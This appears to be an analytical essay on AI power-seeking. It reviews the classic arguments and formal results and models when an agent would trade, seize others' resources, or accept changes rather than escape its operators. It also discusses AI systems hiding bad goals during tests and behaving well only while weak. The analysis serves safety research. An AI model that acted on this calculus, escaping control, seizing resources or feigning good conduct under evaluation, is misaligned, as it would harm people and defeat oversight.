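| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.014 | 1 |

An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. If it gives up nothing by acquiring them, even a tiny increase in its chance of success is worth having, so the agent with the 100-unit project will go on building its reserve. A goal that requires few resources at any one time can also require an unlimited amount in total. An agent that needs only 100 units a year but wants to survive as long as possible may want to store fuel for a billion years.

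An agent with a linear goal will risk an accidental war or a rebellion if the gain is large enough, but it has more to lose as it grows. If it has 10,000 units, it should risk them all for another 100 only if the chance of losing is below about 1 percent, and if it has a million, that threshold drops to about 0.01 percent. If each acquisition carries the same small risk of ruin, even this agent will eventually turn down small gains and pursue only large ones.

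## What this does to arguments that AI systems would seek power

An agent that always wants more power may still hold back if other actors would penalize it for gaining power. The best-known writers on power-seeking AI differ widely in how much they discuss those other actors.

### Rivals in the classic arguments

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro did much to start the discussion. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted these drives. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that they would seek resources because more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal.

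The talk describes other agents in two roles. Some are adversaries who exploit irrational behaviour, for example by offering a confused system bets that it will accept and is certain to lose. Others are enemies, whom a system might deter by giving itself a desire for revenge and revealing it. The talk describes no agents who arm themselves or form alliances in response to the system's growth.

Rivals matter more in Omohundro's later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Omohundro expected systems to take other people's resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", but didn't explain when a system would prefer trade to murder. The essay also describes systems weak enough to be coerced. A defeated military system might accept changes to its goals to avoid being destroyed, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. Omohundro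 proposed restraining AI systems with laws and enforcement, as societies do with human sociopaths. Such laws would work only on systems that the enforcers could still punish.

Bostrom is more explicit about rivals. His case for unlimited resource acquisition concerns a *singleton*, in this case a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. It could launch a probe that copies itself and gathers resources from one star system after another, so further growth would take very little effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to defend it. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents competing with others of similar power. If an agent can't rule out powerful rivals, strategic considerations that nobody fully understands may qualify the argument in important ways. So the strongest version of the classic argument has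 always been about an agent that is already dominant.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, and what happens in each depends only on its present state and what the agent does there. Resources let the agent do more, so they are "never detrimental". The agent is in the same situation as the farmer alone on an island. The model can include other agents only if the main agent already has a way to predict how they will affect its results.

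One of their examples is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It gains a unit of energy by burning a bit and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it has 100 zeros of its own, and people who can't stop it live in a region of another 100 bits that it doesn't care about. If it leaves them alone, it has to burn half of its own bits to turn the other half into 1s, so it ends up with 50. If it burns theirs, it ends up with 100.

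### Most goals, with and without a rival

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what share of possible goals would make power worth seeking. It uses *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A goal assigns a reward to each state. An agent has more power in a state if it could earn more reward from there, on average across many different goals.

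A simple fork shows how the proof works. The left branch leads to one permanent end state, and the right branch leads to a choice of three. If a goal assigns a different reward to each of the four end states, those rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so going right is best under most versions of the goal. Being switched off is usually a single end state, like the left branch, so avoiding it is best under most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many agents that don't choose perfectly.

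The fixed rules can include a rival with fixed habits, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, one of Turner and colleagues' examples, but not a rival that works out the agent's plans and changes its own in response. More options can hurt an agent that faces such a rival. If a car's owner would accept $5,000, a buyer who can prove they can't pay more will get it for that price, while a buyer known to have $10,000 may pay much more.

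Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Whether they can depends on how strong the people are. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. A post on Turner's website, *lower stakes alignment scenario*, describes a case in which even an AI with bad goals has no instrumental reason to seek power over people, because it acts only in one half of the universe and they all live in the other.

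Adding a rival to the fork changes how many goals favour power. Suppose the rewards at the four end states are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Going right is then better for 75 percent of goals. Now suppose that rivals see the agent turn right and destroy it with probability p, which leaves it with nothing. The share of goals that favour going right becomes

(1 − p) × 75%.

If p is one third, the goals are evenly split. If p is 90 percent, only 7.5 percent of goals favour going right. An agent whose rivals can't stop it has a p close to zero, so the original result holds almost unchanged.

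### The revised argument

The threshold claim can be used to repair the classic argument as follows:

1. More resources would help an agent achieve most unbounded goals.
2. The exceptions arise because others respond to the agent's growth.
3. A sufficiently superior AI faces no response that could do it much harm.
4. So for such an AI the exceptions lapse, and it has reason to acquire more.

Like the threshold claim, the conclusion applies only to an AI that is already superior.

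### Whether resources serve most goals

Resources and power don't always increase together. For Tarsney, an agent gains power when it becomes able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to bring them about with better odds. If a new position improves an agent's odds of success whatever outcome it pursues, an agent with almost any randomly chosen goal will prefer that position and accept some risk to get it.

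Tarsney's definition of power already takes other people's reactions into account. A state that builds an army and provokes its neighbours may no longer be able to choose peace, so it hasn't clearly gained power in this sense, even though it has more soldiers. Strategic costs therefore show that resources don't always bring power, but they don't refute Tarsney's result about power. Tarsney says that linking resources to power involves "quite a bit of idealization".

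Agents may also want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, than in the second, where its chance of avoiding it is about 92 percent. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance of getting it is 25 percent instead of 11.

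Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An AI's goals also matter to its rivals, because an AI that mainly wants to prevent one disaster might settle for strong defences, while one that wants a single unlikely outcome has more reason to expand.

Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful to nearly every agent but does not count power among them. Gallow notes that power is easy to prove useful if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examined several of the mathematical results, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, and according to Tarsney found that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe.

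Thorstad also distinguishes between a goal being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. An agent may see that theft would help it but refuse to steal because it has scruples. A result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests how strong those scruples would have to be. They prove that an agent that cares somewhat about a region will still take resources from it if this lets the agent gain more elsewhere than it could lose there. By the same reasoning, a scruple worth 10 units would stop an agent that could gain 5 by stealing, but not one that could gain 50. An AI might therefore keep its scruples while it is weak and override them when it is strong, even if nobody has ever threatened to punish it. This wouldn't happen with a scruple that the agent won't trade for any gain.

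"Most goals" means most of the goals that someone might draw at random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good ones. Tarsney suggests that someone who knew nothing about an AI should think it as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. Developers who train for the aversion know more than that, though they may not know whether the training worked. The first premise is plausible for an agent that maximizes an unbounded quantity, but real AI systems won't necessarily be such agents, and many goals need only limited resources.

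An agent can also have an incentive to gain power without being motivated to seek it. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an agent that pursues problematic objectives in unintended ways will generally have incentives to gain and keep power, "other things equal". A chess program might win more games if it had more computer chips, but an ordinary chess program can't represent the idea of buying them. If its rivals all vanished, it would have even more to gain from acquiring chips but still no tendency to do so. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some others on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world, so his case for concern probably depends less on the threshold claim than Bostrom's does.

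### Exceptions that survive without rivals

The second premise is too strong. Bostrom says that even a singleton might decide not to develop a technology because it has no use for it, finds it too expensive, or has values that forbid it. It might also have made a binding promise, or fear that its own organisation will not last. For example, a world government might choose not to develop a weapon that rebels could one day seize.

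Most of these reasons have nothing to do with outside rivals, so they would still apply when those rivals became harmless. The fear of rebels is about how others inside the organisation would respond. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only the exceptions that come from rivals. That also weakens the conclusion, which becomes that superiority removes one important group of reasons for restraint but not the others.

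### Who an AI's rivals would be

An AI that is far more capable than any person may not be far more capable than everyone who could oppose it combined. Its opponents would have other AI systems to help them find its weaknesses, guard computer networks and plan a response. Some of those systems might also have goals that the first AI's success would frustrate.

Computing power gives a rough idea of how large the lead would need to be. Suppose a system's strength is its skill multiplied by its share of the world's computing power. A system with 5 percent of that power would need more than 19 times the skill of the systems running on the other 95 percent to outweigh them all. If systems with only half of that 95 percent opposed it, it would need about 9.5 times their skill. The threshold depends on which systems oppose it, as in the ruling-coalition model.

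The AI may also have allies. A million copies of one model run by the same developer may act as a single party if they all want the same thing, or compete if each wants resources for itself. Different companies' models could also cooperate against the people who run them, in which case adding more AI systems would not restrain the first one.

Skill also doesn't by itself give an AI control of the chips, electricity supply and data centre it depends on. It might gain control of such things by earning money, persuading people or breaking into computers, but each of these takes time and may attract attention. Until then, an operator might still be able to switch off a system that could outthink everyone. The third premise requires an AI to have turned its ability into resources that others can't take back.

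### Trade and law

One way to reduce the risk of conflict is to make peace more profitable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued that people and advanced AI systems could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. They proposed giving AI systems basic legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Both sides could then profit from many small trades, and an attack would put future profits at risk.

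Others have argued that capable systems would cooperate even without such a plan. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, for example, expected intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for so many goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. They think it is reasonable to expect trade from a machine that is not much more powerful than the whole human race. But they would expect a machine with a decisive strategic advantage to rearrange the places where people live if it could gain far more that way.

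The universe of bits shows where the change would come. Suppose the people in the other region will give the agent 20 units of energy in exchange for something it loses nothing by giving, such as advice. It can use this energy to turn 20 of its zeros into ones. It then burns 40 of the remaining 80 and changes the other 40, so it ends up with 60 ones. If it burns the people's region instead, it gets 100 ones, but the people may be able to retaliate by destroying some of them.

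| Ones the people can destroy | Result of leaving them alone | Result of trading | Result of seizing their region | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Trade |
| 45 | 50 | 60 | 55 | Trade |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Seize |
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 100 | Seize |

The agent changes its behaviour when the people can no longer destroy 40 ones. Its goal and the value of the trade are the same in every row. Better terms would lower the threshold. If the people offered 60 units of energy, the agent would get 80 ones by trading, and they could keep the peace by threatening to destroy just over 20.

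The principle of comparative advantage implies that people could still trade profitably with an AI that was better than them at everything, because the AI would gain by concentrating on what it did best. This doesn't guarantee that the AI would want to keep its trading partners. If it gained 1 unit a year from trading with a town but could gain 5 by covering the town with solar panels, it would need some other reason to leave the town alone.

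The physicist Frank Tipler thought that machines would leave people alone because resources elsewhere are abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an AI could take those resources and Earth's as well. They estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other living things. An AI with no concern for people would leave Earth's resources alone only if the drawbacks of taking them, including people's ability to resist, outweighed the benefits.

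Law could still protect people who were too weak to enforce it if someone else enforced it. An AI might keep its contracts with people because other AI systems would punish it for breaking them. Those systems would have a reason to punish it if they relied on the same courts to protect their own property. But they might instead agree on a legal system that protected only AI systems. People would then need something to offer them, or some AI systems that wanted to protect people for people's own sake.

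A system could also make a lasting commitment while it was still weak. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it. An AI might do this more convincingly than a government if others could inspect its goals, but that would require much more reliable methods than anyone has demonstrated.

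People have the most bargaining power while an AI system still needs their consent. Suppose a system would achieve all of its goals by escaping its operators and none of them if it tried and failed. It does better to accept changes that preserve 30 percent of its goals if its chance of escaping is 10 percent, but to refuse them if its chance is 50 percent. Omohundro's defeated machine, which accepts changes to its goals to avoid destruction, is like the system with a 10 percent chance.

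### Good conduct under parity

If the same goal can make trade the better choice below the threshold and seizure the better choice above it, years of honest trading may be weak evidence of what a system would do once it was dominant. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be one that would obey the law in any circumstances or one that obeys it only as long as doing so serves its goal. The first kind never breaks a contract, and the second breaks one in 10,000 by mistake. After 1,000 honest trades, the probability that the system is the first kind has risen only from 50 to about 52 percent.

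A case in which the system believed it could safely seize everything would be much more informative. If the second kind of system would hold back only 10 percent of the time, a single refusal would raise the chance from 50 to about 91 percent. But the test works only if the system believes the opportunity is real, and a system capable of taking over the world may also be good at recognizing tests. If it suspected one, it would behave well whatever its goals.

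Smaller situations offer some evidence of whether an AI system has scruples. A system already has great power over a confused customer who will accept any bill it sends, or over a weaker program that does whatever it asks. If it treats them fairly when nobody seems able to check, that is better evidence than fair treatment of a large company with good lawyers. The evidence is still limited, because the system may expect its developer to find out later, and it has much less to gain from cheating one customer than from taking over a country.

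Good conduct under parity is some evidence that a system is safe, because it rules out systems that would start a fight even when they were likely to lose. It is stronger evidence about a system that doesn't base its conduct on its chances of winning. If training has given a system a settled habit of honesty, rather than a goal that honesty serves, the habit may continue after the threat of punishment has gone. A developer therefore needs to know why the system behaves well, which a record of its behaviour may not show.

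### Experiments with a much more capable agent

Turner and colleagues' definition of power covers a single agent. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) and the two posts before it extended the definition to two agents, one standing for a human and the other for an AI, and tested it in small simulated worlds. In one experiment, the agents move around a grid of nine cells. An agent has the most options at the centre, where it can move in any of four directions and quickly reach every other cell, and the fewest in a corner.

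The human agent first learns the best way to act while alone. The researchers then freeze its behaviour and let the AI learn the best way to act in the human agent's presence. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behaviour would seem fixed by comparison. The researchers repeat the process for many pairs of goals and measure how well each agent can expect to do from every combination of positions.

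When the human and the AI have exactly the same goal, the human does better if the AI has more options, because the AI will use them to get what both want. When their goals are unrelated, the human does best in the centre with the AI in a corner. An AI with more options is then usually worse for the human, even though their final goals don't conflict. In the settings they studied, Harris and simonsdsuo found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless someone made an effort to align the goals.

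The experiments assume the third premise, so they can't test it. The human never learns new behavior after meeting the AI, so it can't arm itself, look for allies or attack early. In the notation used for the threshold claim, b(r) is constant and the response effect is zero. The results show how a weaker party might fare against an AI that had already passed the threshold. In reply to a reader, the researchers agreed that their set-up was a useful model of that extreme case but not really of the period before it.

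A closer test of the threshold claim would let the human agent keep learning. Researchers could start with two agents that learn equally fast, then make the AI learn ten, a hundred and a thousand times as fast, and see whether extra resources ever leave the AI worse off. If the threshold claim is right, these losses should shrink as the difference in speed grows. Adding a third agent would show whether the weaker ones learn to cooperate against the strongest.

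### How far apart the leading systems are

In late 2026, several developers' leading models are close in measured ability. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic, one of these developers, was speeding up.

A company can pull further ahead in ability without increasing its lead in time. Suppose the ability of the best models doubles every four months, and a rival is three months behind. The leader's models are about 1.7 times as able as the rival's. If ability starts doubling every two months at both companies, and the rival is still three months behind, the ratio rises to about 2.8. If the leader alone speeds up, its models will be about 13 times as able as the rival's after a year.

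METR's finding concerns only Anthropic, so it doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Other developers may be speeding up just as much, or may catch up by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or stealing its models. Anthropic's progress could also slow again. But similar scores on public tests don't guarantee that the companies are equally advanced, because each may have better unreleased models.

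Even a 13-fold advantage in ability would not by itself put an AI system past the threshold. The company would still own the chips and could try to shut the system down, and the company's rivals would have most of the world's computing power. A company could also increase its lead over other companies while keeping its AI systems' lead over the company itself small, for example by limiting what the systems could do without permission.

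A close race between companies could still leave people too weak to matter. Several AI systems could be evenly matched with one another but all far stronger than any group of people without AI. None would have overwhelming superiority over the others, and each would still have to worry about them. But people might be in the position of the weakest player in the ruling-coalition model, which got nothing because it was too weak to be a useful ally.
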